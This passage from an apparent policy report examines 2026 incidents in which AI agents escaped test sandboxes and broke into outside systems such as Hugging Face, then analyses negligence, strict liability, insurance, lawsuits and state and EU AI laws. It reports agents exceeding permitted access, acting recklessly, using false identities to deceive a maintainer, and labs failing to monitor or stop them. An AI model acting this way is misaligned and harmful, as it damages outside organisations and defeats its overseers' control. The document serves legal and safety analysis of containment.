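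AISI's precautions also mainly protected AISI. The sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other computers but gave people elsewhere on the internet much less protection. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in the spring. Irregular observes that most security systems protect an organisation from attackers, and that few tools protect outsiders from an organisation's own models. An organisation that overlooks this risk to outsiders could spend much more on security and still leave them unprotected.

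AISI probably responded best of the organisations involved. Its own security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on July 28, no more than three days after the tests began. Two much richer labs took longer to discover their own containment failures. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because AISI knew its agents were online and had just read about OpenAI's failure. Still, it suggests that a public body with an ordinary security team can notice a containment failure quickly.

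### The incidents compared

In this table, "time to notice" runs from the first known problem in the incident to the day someone responsible for the model or the test recognised it. OpenAI's 12 days, for example, run from July 8, when its agents reached the internet, to July 20.

| Incident | Who ran the environment | Missing layer | Time to notice | Who noticed | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
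| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Effective authority to stop; isolation also failed | 12 days | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its agents | Decisions to continue and restart, with unknown flaws contributing |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed incidents, from April | Irregular | Isolation and live monitoring | Up to about 3 months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Misunderstanding and an unchecked connection |
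| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Irregular | Isolation and live monitoring | About 7 months | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | The same |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google models tested by Irregular | Irregular | Isolation | Not disclosed | Irregular told the labs in late July | The same |
| AISI's cyber test, July | AISI | Isolation, by choice; live monitoring | Up to 3 days | AISI's security team | Decision to allow internet access without enough supervision |

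No organisation involved in these cases has said that it wanted a precaution but lacked the resources for it. This is only limited evidence that resources were not the cause, because a frontier lab could not plausibly claim to be short of money and Irregular would not want to tell its clients that it was short of staff. But the companies' accounts of what went wrong support the same conclusion. Most of the missing precautions required few resources, and at least one organisation involved in each test had the resources for the more demanding ones.

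A shortage of money among the victims might explain how long they took to notice the intrusions. Hugging Face found its intruder within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Irregular says the real website in its scenario lacked several common security measures. If the organisations that a lab's models could reach online cannot afford good defences, the lab has more reason to keep its models contained.

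### How much the known cases can prove

Three of the table's five rows involve the same supplier and, if Irregular is right, the same underlying problem. Counting those rows as one failure leaves three separate breakdowns, at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI. Three cases are too few to show that money rarely matters, but they do show that having plenty of it isn't enough to prevent a failure.

Most of what is known about the causes also comes from the organisations that failed. Anthropic has already had to correct its account. In July it reported three incidents and considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it reported four, and concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed, so the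 open connection is just as important a cause as before, though a less complete explanation.

Outside investigators have so far examined the models more closely than the decisions of the people who ran them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concentrated on how the agents at OpenAI had behaved and could say little about why staff let the tests continue.

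Two later publications from METR also leave the question open. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal August report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although METR says the company made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. On November 5 METR published a much longer investigation of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, but this was separate from METR's inquiry into the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

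The incident inquiry has better terms. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Since October, METR has been able to publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic without the company's prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Under those terms, METR could answer Casar's question about who was supposed to read the logs.

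Small research organisations hardly appear in this evidence, so it doesn't show that they contain their models better than frontier labs do. One exception is METR, which said in a post of August 31 that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside (METR, 2026). That is encouraging, but Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and METR has promised a more detailed update.

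The same post describes two attacks on METR by outsiders. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. No model got out, so these were not containment failures. But METR, a small organisation, had left a connection open without knowing it, as a much richer one had.

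Larger labs have more incidents to report partly because they run more tests, and they are better equipped to detect those incidents. A university group may not keep complete records, let alone use an AI model to read millions of them. It may also go unnoticed by journalists and members of Congress, who have less reason to ask for its logs.

If 100 small groups each did 300 test runs, with containment weak enough to allow one break-in per 47,000 runs, as in Anthropic's first review, they would do 30,000 runs in total. The chance that no group had a break-in to report would be slightly more than 50%, even if every group searched its records perfectly.

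## What tort law says about a defendant's means

If an AI model breaks into a company's servers during a test, the company could sue whoever ran the test for negligence. The court would compare the tester's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, and would normally not consider the tester's wealth.

In *British Railways Board v Herrington* (1972), a House of Lords case about a child who strayed onto an electrified railway line, Lord Reid said that someone who chooses an activity that affects the public, such as driving a car, must act as a reasonable person with adequate skill, knowledge and resources would. Anyone who can't do that should not take up the activity. A driver who can't afford to repair her brakes, for example, must not drive.

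Inexperience is no excuse either. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), the Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard of care for a junior hospital doctor who was still learning. But it found that he had met the standard, because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work. A start-up with no containment engineers could similarly ask the lab that supplied the model to check the sandbox.

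A court can consider what a precaution costs, as it does under the Hand formula, without asking whether the defendant could pay for it. Courts consider wealth more openly once they have found serious fault. American juries can award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, and a sum that would ruin a non-profit might have little effect on a large company. In *Adams v Murakami* (1991), the California Supreme Court required plaintiffs seeking punitive damages to present evidence of the defendant's finances.

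### Skill, knowledge and custom

Wealth doesn't change the standard of care, but expertise can. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats skill or knowledge beyond that of most people as one of the circumstances in deciding whether someone was reasonably careful. A mountain guide who takes friends across a glacier must use what she knows about crevasses, even if an ordinary walker would not have seen the danger.

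Frontier labs have much of this kind of expertise. OpenAI employs people who design sandboxes, and one of its teams had noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A court could ask what a reasonable developer with that expertise and warning would have done on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. American courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to their employer, so it would not help OpenAI much that its incident response leaders had not heard what the team saw.

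The same rule applies to experts who have little money. A professor who helped write a cyber benchmark may know more about its dangers than most engineers at a large company, and a court could hold her to that knowledge. Wealthy labs can afford to hire more experts, so they will usually owe more care under this rule. But a wealthy company that had just started testing models would not owe more on this ground than an experienced non-profit.

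A defendant's knowledge also affects whether it should have foreseen the harm. A July 2026 commentary on Mondaq discusses what Hugging Face would have to prove if it sued OpenAI in England, namely that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", and the commentary considers whether that means the first escape was unforeseeable. What has since come out about May makes that defence harder for OpenAI. It would now be hard for others too, because even a university group running a similar test presumably knows about the incident.

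A lab might also argue that it did what every other lab was doing. In 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges. The tugs towing them, including the *T.J. Hooper*, had no working radio receivers and missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand, who later devised the Hand formula, ruled in 1932 that this was no defence. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the decision rested on how little a receiver cost compared with the lost cargo.

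On this reasoning, the four labs that used Irregular's test environment could not defend themselves by pointing out that none of them had checked its internet connection. Checking it was a small burden, as buying a radio receiver was for a tug owner. A small evaluator would have had to check it too, just as the owner of a single tug needed a radio as much as the owner of a fleet.

Custom is evidence of what is reasonable, though not conclusive. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can therefore carry legal weight in the United States without new legislation. If a lab publicly recommends several independent layers of security, plaintiffs can measure its own conduct against that recommendation. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care taken by the people behind it. Courts would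 then focus on what a lab built rather than how much it could have spent.

A defendant's size could still matter when a court chooses whom to compare it with. If the leading labs all pay for automated escape attempts, a hacked company suing a university might argue that this has become the custom for everyone who runs cyber tests. The university would reply that its trade is academic research, where nobody does this. The court would have to decide which trade the university was in, and the danger of the test would be a strong reason to compare the university with the labs.

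### Hazards that nobody chose

English and Commonwealth courts do consider a defendant's means in one group of cases, mostly about fires, floods and landslides. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), lightning set fire to a tree on a farm in Western Australia. The owner had the tree cut down but did not put the fire out with water. When the wind rose, the fire spread and damaged his neighbours' land. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, held him liable.

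Lord Wilberforce said that an occupier must act against a hazard on his land even if he did not create it. But he thought it unjust to demand more than the occupier could manage, because the occupier "had this hazard thrust upon him through no seeking or fault of his own". He said the law should expect less of the infirm than of the able-bodied, and less of a small owner than of one with greater resources and more at stake. A small owner who did what he could and promptly asked his neighbour for help might have done enough. These remarks about money did not decide the case, since the farmer could have put the fire out with little effort and at no expense. In *Abbahall Ltd v Smee* (2002), the Court of Appeal quoted them at length, along with the later judgments that built on them.

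In *Leakey v The National Trust* (1979), the Court of Appeal held the Trust, a conservation charity, liable after earth fell from a large natural mound it owned in Somerset onto the land of neighbouring houses. The mound had cracked after a very dry summer and a wet autumn. Lord Justice Megaw said that where a remedy was expensive, a court should consider what "the particular man – not the average man" could be expected to do, including whether he could find the money. The neighbours' ability to protect themselves might also count.

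Megaw expected judges to make a broad assessment of means without examining anyone's bank account. He gave the example of a stream that floods the land next door. An owner who could prevent this by clearing away debris would have to do so. If only expensive works would help, the owner might satisfy his duty by letting the neighbours carry them out on his land at their own expense.

In *Holbeck Hall Hotel Limited v Scarborough Borough Council* (2000), a massive landslip destroyed part of the ground under a four-star hotel, which then had to be demolished. The local council owned the land between the hotel and the sea. The hotel's owners won at trial, but the Court of Appeal held the council not liable. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith's main reason was that the landslip did vastly more damage than the council could have foreseen without further geological investigation, and that the defect lay as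 much in the hotel's land as in the council's. Student summaries nevertheless present this as a case about resources, and he did use the phrase "measured duty of care" for the limited duty that *Goldman* and *Leakey* had created.

In *Abbahall*, Miss Smee owned the upper two floors and the roof of a London building, and Abbahall owned the ground floor. She had let the roof fall into disrepair, so water leaked into the ground floor and masonry was at risk of falling on visitors. Abbahall paid for some repairs and sued to recover the cost. The trial judge accepted that Miss Smee lived on state benefits and ordered her to pay only a quarter of it.

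The Court of Appeal raised Miss Smee's share of the roof costs to half and held that her poverty made no difference. Mr Justice Munby said that if she could not afford her share, "she is choosing to live in a property she cannot afford". He thought it absurd that her share might rise if she won the lottery, or that a neighbour's bill might grow because a prosperous owner moved out and a spendthrift moved in. He reasoned that the roof protected both parties, so both should pay in proportion to the benefit.

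### Could a lab use this reasoning?

A frontier lab could hardly claim a measured duty of care for its own tests. It trains the model, switches off the safeguards and starts the run, so nobody has thrust the hazard upon it. In OpenAI's case, the hazard was the agents it had put behind the barrier. OpenAI might say that the unknown flaws in its supplier's software were thrust upon it, but those flaws were gaps in the barrier.

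A small research organisation, such as a university group, chooses whether to give a capable model hacking tools, so it resembles the driver in Lord Reid's example more than the farmer in *Goldman*. Munby's remark about Miss Smee also fits a group that runs a test it cannot afford to contain. *Abbahall* is only a partial precedent, since the judge confined his reasoning to cases like the one before him. The tester's position is also weaker than Miss Smee's in one respect, because Abbahall had to contribute as it also sheltered under the roof, whereas a hacked company gets nothing from the test and has no reason to share the cost.

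Splitting costs in proportion to benefit might be more useful between a lab and its evaluator. Suppose a safer test environment costs $3 million and the lab gets five-sixths of the benefit because it will sell the model. The lab would then pay $2.5 million and the evaluator $500,000, even if the evaluator were rich. No court has applied *Abbahall* this way, but the two could agree to such a split in their contract.

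In the 2026 incidents, the measured duty fits the owner of an intermediate system much better than it fits the lab. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI's agents passed through an outside system on their way to Hugging Face, and the owner of such a system has a hazard thrust upon it. If a small charity discovered another organisation's agents on its server, it might do enough by disconnecting the server and promptly warning the lab and the likely victims. A large cloud company could reasonably have to do more. The cases so far concern land, so a court would have to extend them to computers.

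### The criticism of "means test liability"

The measured duty has critics even where it applies. Fea, in *Means Test Liability* (1983), complained that *Leakey* had replaced the reasonable man with an individual occupier "complete with his bank accounts, credit cards" and personal quirks. She also doubted that judges could assess a defendant's resources in a complicated case as easily as Megaw expected.

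Fea also thought the results would be unfair, because a poor owner who had been extremely careless might be treated more leniently than a rich one who had been very careful. Companies and public bodies that look after parks and reserves might face a duty that grew with their budgets, and might respond by providing fewer parks and reserves. This resembles Kolt's worry that a heavier duty would keep well-resourced companies from building specialised AI agents.

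Her complaint about carelessness is the more persuasive one for containment. A small group that left a connection open through indifference would have no moral claim to leniency, whatever its budget. The fear of an ever-growing duty seems exaggerated, because even in *Goldman* the duty extends only to what is reasonable. Nolan (2013), in *Varying the Standard of Care in Negligence*, includes the subjective standard among the variations that favour defendants, while noting that it might help the claimant in a particular case. The subjective standard usually excuses defendants with few resources rather than demanding extra care from those with many.

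Fea preferred the older law of nuisance, which balanced the interests of neighbouring landowners. If the occupier lacked the means to remove a hazard, the neighbour could enter the land and remove it. The owner of a distant server cannot similarly enter a laboratory to stop a test they do not know about.

### Data-security rules that mention size

Lawmakers have sometimes made size count even when an organisation chooses to take on the risk. The Security Rule under HIPAA, an American health-privacy law, applies to hospitals, insurers and others that hold electronic health records. In choosing their security measures, they must take four things into account:

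- "the size, complexity, and capabilities" of the organisation
- its technical infrastructure and the security capabilities of its hardware and software
- "the costs of security measures"
- the probability and criticality of the risks to the health information

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires organisations to provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In deciding what is appropriate, they must consider "the state of the art, the costs of implementation", the nature and purposes of their data processing, and how likely and severe the risks to people are. The article does not list an organisation's size among these factors.

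HIPAA is the better precedent for a lower standard for small research organisations, because it explicitly mentions size and capabilities. But small clinics must keep medical records to treat patients, and closing the clinics would harm the people the rule protects. A small research group can usually choose a safer experiment, so the case for flexibility is weaker for dangerous cyber tests than for clinics.

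The flexibility also has limits. The Security Rule divides its detailed specifications into "required" ones, such as carrying out a risk analysis, and "addressable" ones, such as logging users off automatically. An organisation may replace an addressable measure with an equivalent one if the original would not be reasonable in its circumstances, but even a small organisation must carry out the risk analysis. In January 2025 the US health department proposed making nearly all the specifications required.

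European regulators have been strict about cost as well. Article 25 of the GDPR, which covers data protection in the design of systems, also mentions the cost of implementation. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on that article, an organisation may choose a cheaper measure if it is effective, but an inability to pay does not excuse breaking the law. A containment rule could treat cost in the same way, by letting a small group use a simpler sandbox only if it worked.

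### Strict liability

Strict liability also avoids arguments about what a tester could afford, because the tester is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, points out that American courts already apply strict liability to activities that remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, such as blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste.

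Porcaro thinks that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what the latest research required of a careful lab. It would also give companies a financial reason to develop better safeguards, since they could no longer leave other people to pay for their failures.

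This argument fits some of the 2026 failures better than others. A careful blasting crew can still injure a passer-by, but Anthropic's models would have stayed inside their test environment if someone had closed the connection. Ordinary care would have prevented those break-ins, so a negligence claim might have been enough. The argument fits OpenAI's case better because unknown flaws helped its agents get out, although OpenAI also restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing.

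The type of harm may be a bigger legal obstacle. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of physical harm. The break-ins of 2026 exposed data but injured nobody. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack threatened physical harm, and that state legislatures could also act. Negligence claims face a similar difficulty because courts in the United States and England are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

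Strict liability would not necessarily lead to stronger containment. In the invented example, the small group would still not buy the $3 million containment system, because paying an average of $150,000 a year in damages would be cheaper. But its victims would receive compensation, whereas under negligence they would get nothing if the group had reasonably gone without the system.

Porcaro suggests the company hosting a model and the user running it might share liability "jointly and severally", which means the victim can collect the full amount from either. A victim would pursue the richer one. If the same rule covered a lab and a small evaluator, the lab could end up paying for the evaluator's mistake, so it would have good reason to inspect the evaluator's sandbox before sending a model.

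### When the defendant cannot pay

Strict liability gives an organisation less reason to take care if it lacks the assets to pay the damages it would owe, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

The small group's figures show how this happens. As before, each of the group's 300 runs a year has a one in 20,000 chance of a $10 million break-in, and disconnecting its test machines for $30,000 a year would prevent 80 percent of break-ins. The table adds the cost of disconnecting to the damages or insurance premiums the group would expect to pay each year.

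| Group's position | Yearly cost if it stays connected | Yearly cost if it disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $10 million | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Can pay only $1 million | $15,000 | $33,000 |
| Has full insurance, priced at the expected harm | $150,000 | $60,000 |

A group that could pay for the harm in full would disconnect. A group with only $1 million would save money by staying connected, even though spending $30,000 to disconnect would prevent $120,000 of expected harm. Only groups with more than $2.5 million in assets would save money by disconnecting. The calculation assumes that the group cares only about money, but a university would also worry about its reputation. Some economists add that an organisation close to bankruptcy might spend more on care, because its creditors would otherwise get the money. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that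 this effect matters little when accidents are very unlikely.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. The insurer charges for the full expected harm and reduces the premium when the group disconnects its machines. This works only if the insurer can check that the machines are disconnected.

In 2025 Trout, who works at a company that underwrites AI risks, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a sudden $20 billion judgment, that several start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI's position was unclear. He counted Anthropic among the vulnerable start-ups, but thought it the most likely of them to raise the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since then, so his list is out of date, but an evaluator with 50 employees still could not pay that much.

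Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main reason AI developers might take too little care. He put more weight on the race for customers, the overconfidence of young companies, and competitors benefiting from safety research without paying for it. He therefore recommends compulsory insurance only for the few frontier developers, and only for catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and none could use its own subsidiary as the insurer. Ideally the labs would jointly own the insurer, just as the operators of American nuclear plants jointly own one of their insurers.

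This would help prevent disasters at the largest labs, but it would leave out the organisations least able to compensate a victim. A separate requirement could cover them. The group's expected harm of $150,000 a year is 1.5 percent of a $10 million policy. Trout says a common type of liability insurance for technology companies usually costs 0.3 to 3 percent of the coverage, so an ordinary premium might be enough. For catastrophic AI risks, however, he expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent. At that rate the same policy would cost $600,000 to $1 million a year, and many small groups would have to give up the test.

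In the debate that Trout describes, sceptics such as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers would make anyone safer. They point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, and to others that encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. Insurance can also make a client careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. For AI, insurers have few past losses on which to base premiums, and some have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies.

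The liability rule affects how much reason an insurer has to prevent harm. Trout observes that courts often judge negligence by comparing a defendant with the best practice in its industry. An insurer that covered every leading lab could then keep its payouts down by discouraging improvements in that practice. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay whatever the industry's practice was, so it would have more reason to prevent the harm. The *T.J. Hooper* ruling offers some protection against low standards across an industry, but only if a judge is willing to reject the industry's standard.

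### The lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

No court is known to have ruled on what care OpenAI owed before the Hugging Face breach. Two lawsuits could lead to a ruling, but neither depends on what OpenAI could afford.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, in the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, quoted in *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to enter them, without permission. LASST may have trouble proving "knowingly", because OpenAI did not realise until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

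LASST also relies on a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue in defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The quoted wording makes no exception for small organisations, so an evaluator or a university that used a lab's model would lose the defence too. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case.

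LASST does not own the systems the agents entered, so it has to show that the breach harmed it in some other way. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. If a judge rejected that argument, the case could end without a ruling on OpenAI's conduct. The available reports of the suit date from its first days.

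California's attorney general filed the second lawsuit in November. The state says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and IBTimes UK notes that no court had tested the allegations. The state also alleges that a training run continued for two hours on September 20 after OpenAI detected that an agent had left its sandbox. If that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to excuse than the July breach, because by September it knew what its agents could do.

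California seeks a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the maximum would be $400,000, or about 0.002 percent of $20 billion in revenue. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Under the state's unfair competition law, one basis of the suit, a judge may also consider a defendant's "assets, liabilities, and net worth" when setting the penalty. OpenAI's wealth could therefore increase what it pays, up to the maximum, without changing the care it owed. The court order that California seeks could matter more to OpenAI than the penalty, since it could change how the company runs its tests.

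## How AI laws sort developers by size

Courts usually ignore a defendant's wealth when deciding how careful it should have been, but some AI laws take a developer's revenue into account. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law whose heaviest duties fall on AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union bases its heaviest duties mainly on the computing power used to train a model, whatever the developer earns.

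### The three state laws

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning. 25,000 chips that each averaged 400 trillion operations a second would reach it in 116 days. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under the same control) had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

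Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the model's intended uses. It must also tell the state about the most serious safety incidents, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

Each large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

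SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. The other two states' laws have the same gap.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds and most of its wording. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets that office write further rules. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and pay a share of its costs.

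The Illinois House passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must report on whether the company has followed the rules and on the quality of its internal controls. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

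New York's legislators left audits out of the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's SB 53 doesn't require them either, though Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had included them in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he said audits could return under the next governor.

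### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, based on factors such as its test results, its autonomy and how many businesses use it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

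Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

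| | Threshold for the heaviest duties | Start date | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Same as New York |
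| EU, AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a maximum penalty of 3 percent of revenue is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 percent. California's maximum is also only a third of the yearly cost of the containment system in the invented example. A lab that had promised in its framework to buy the system could therefore save money by breaking the promise, unless the state counted several violations.

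### Where the laws stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, only California's and the EU's laws are in force. New York's duties and most of Illinois's begin within a month. Illinois's audit requirement starts later, which gives the auditing profession about a year and a half to develop the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

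Congress could still override state AI laws. In June a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed suspending them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft is known to have become law. The Senate draft could matter more for containment than the state laws do, because a duty of care applies to what a company does as well as to what it publishes.

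### Do the laws cover internal tests?

The state laws also cover unreleased models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model. A large developer's framework must also address the danger that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The act does not define internal use, so a lab might argue that a test doesn't count, but that argument would be weak because the definition of catastrophic risk mentions development.

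The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger limitation. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The $10 million break-in in the invented example is a hundredth of the property-damage threshold, so a lab could leave such break-ins out of its framework.

The state laws also let each lab choose its own precautions. If OpenAI's framework had promised to keep cyber tests off the internet, California could have tried to fine the company for breaking that promise in July. Without such a promise, restarting the tests on July 7 would not have broken this part of the law. Detailed promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring large developers to describe their precautions "in detail". In Illinois, an auditor could at least point out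 where a lab's practice differs from its framework.

It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers models before release. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from developing a model, and Kierans and colleagues argue that a model can become dangerous during training, before anyone uses it. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its first large training run, which supports applying Article 55 before release. A lab testing an unreleased model could still rely on Article 2, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

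The code's safety and security chapter is more specific about containment than any of the state laws. Its signatories promise to sandbox models to stop them from copying themselves out of the company's systems. However, an agent can break into another company's systems without copying itself out, as the agents did in July.

### Would a lab have to report an escape?

The states require developers to report four kinds of incident:

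- theft of a model, or unauthorised access to it, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and no known public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the last kind, deception of the developer, could apply. It does not cover tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so that exception might not have helped the company. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and didn't just get past its barriers. Anthropic's first three incidents fit even less well, because they began with a connection that people had left open. In the British institute's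 test, an agent used false identities, but it was deceiving an outside software maintainer, not the developer.

A state could therefore receive no report of a break-in at another company unless it led to something much worse. The victim could report the break-in itself, because the states also accept reports from the public, but the same definition of an incident applies.

If an incident did qualify, a lab in California would have 15 days after discovering it to report it. In New York and Illinois, the lab would have 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. A regulator in New York could argue that OpenAI's staff had learned enough before July 20, when the company realised that its agents were probably responsible. None of the state laws requires a lab to search its old records, though, so Anthropic could have left its January incident undiscovered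 without missing a deadline.

The European code comes closer to requiring a report. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as a cyberattack. If this rule covered the July test, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to report it. But TNW leaves regulators to decide whether the summer's incidents met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which focuses on harm to people, property, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights.

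### Outside testers

Third-party evaluators have almost no duties under these laws. Irregular, for example, tests models that other companies have trained, so it is neither a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois nor the provider of those models in Europe.

Under the state laws, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation also does not count as deploying it. Otherwise a lab would have to publish its release report before anyone outside could test the model. But under this exception, a lab can send a model to an evaluator without either of them being legally required to check the evaluator's sandbox.

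The lab must still report a qualifying incident involving one of its models, even if the incident happens on someone else's computers. But these laws don't require the evaluator to tell the lab. Irregular told its clients in July, but other evaluators might not.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, even if they train a model above the threshold. California and Illinois have no similar exemption, but few academic groups could afford the computing power to become frontier developers. The EU exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

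### Why legislators chose revenue and computing power

SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must aim for definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply, that are simple to use and that outsiders can verify. Revenue and computing power, which the law uses as thresholds, meet these criteria fairly well, whereas a model's danger is much harder to know in advance. An accountant can calculate revenue, and an engineer can estimate computing power from the number of chips and how long they ran.

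The computing power threshold is a proxy for danger, since models that take more computing power to train tend to be more capable, while the revenue threshold is a proxy for the ability to comply. The California Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it instructed the department to keep the "large" category for "well-resourced frontier developers". This writes the argument from resources into law and also answers the complaint that rules entrench the biggest firms.

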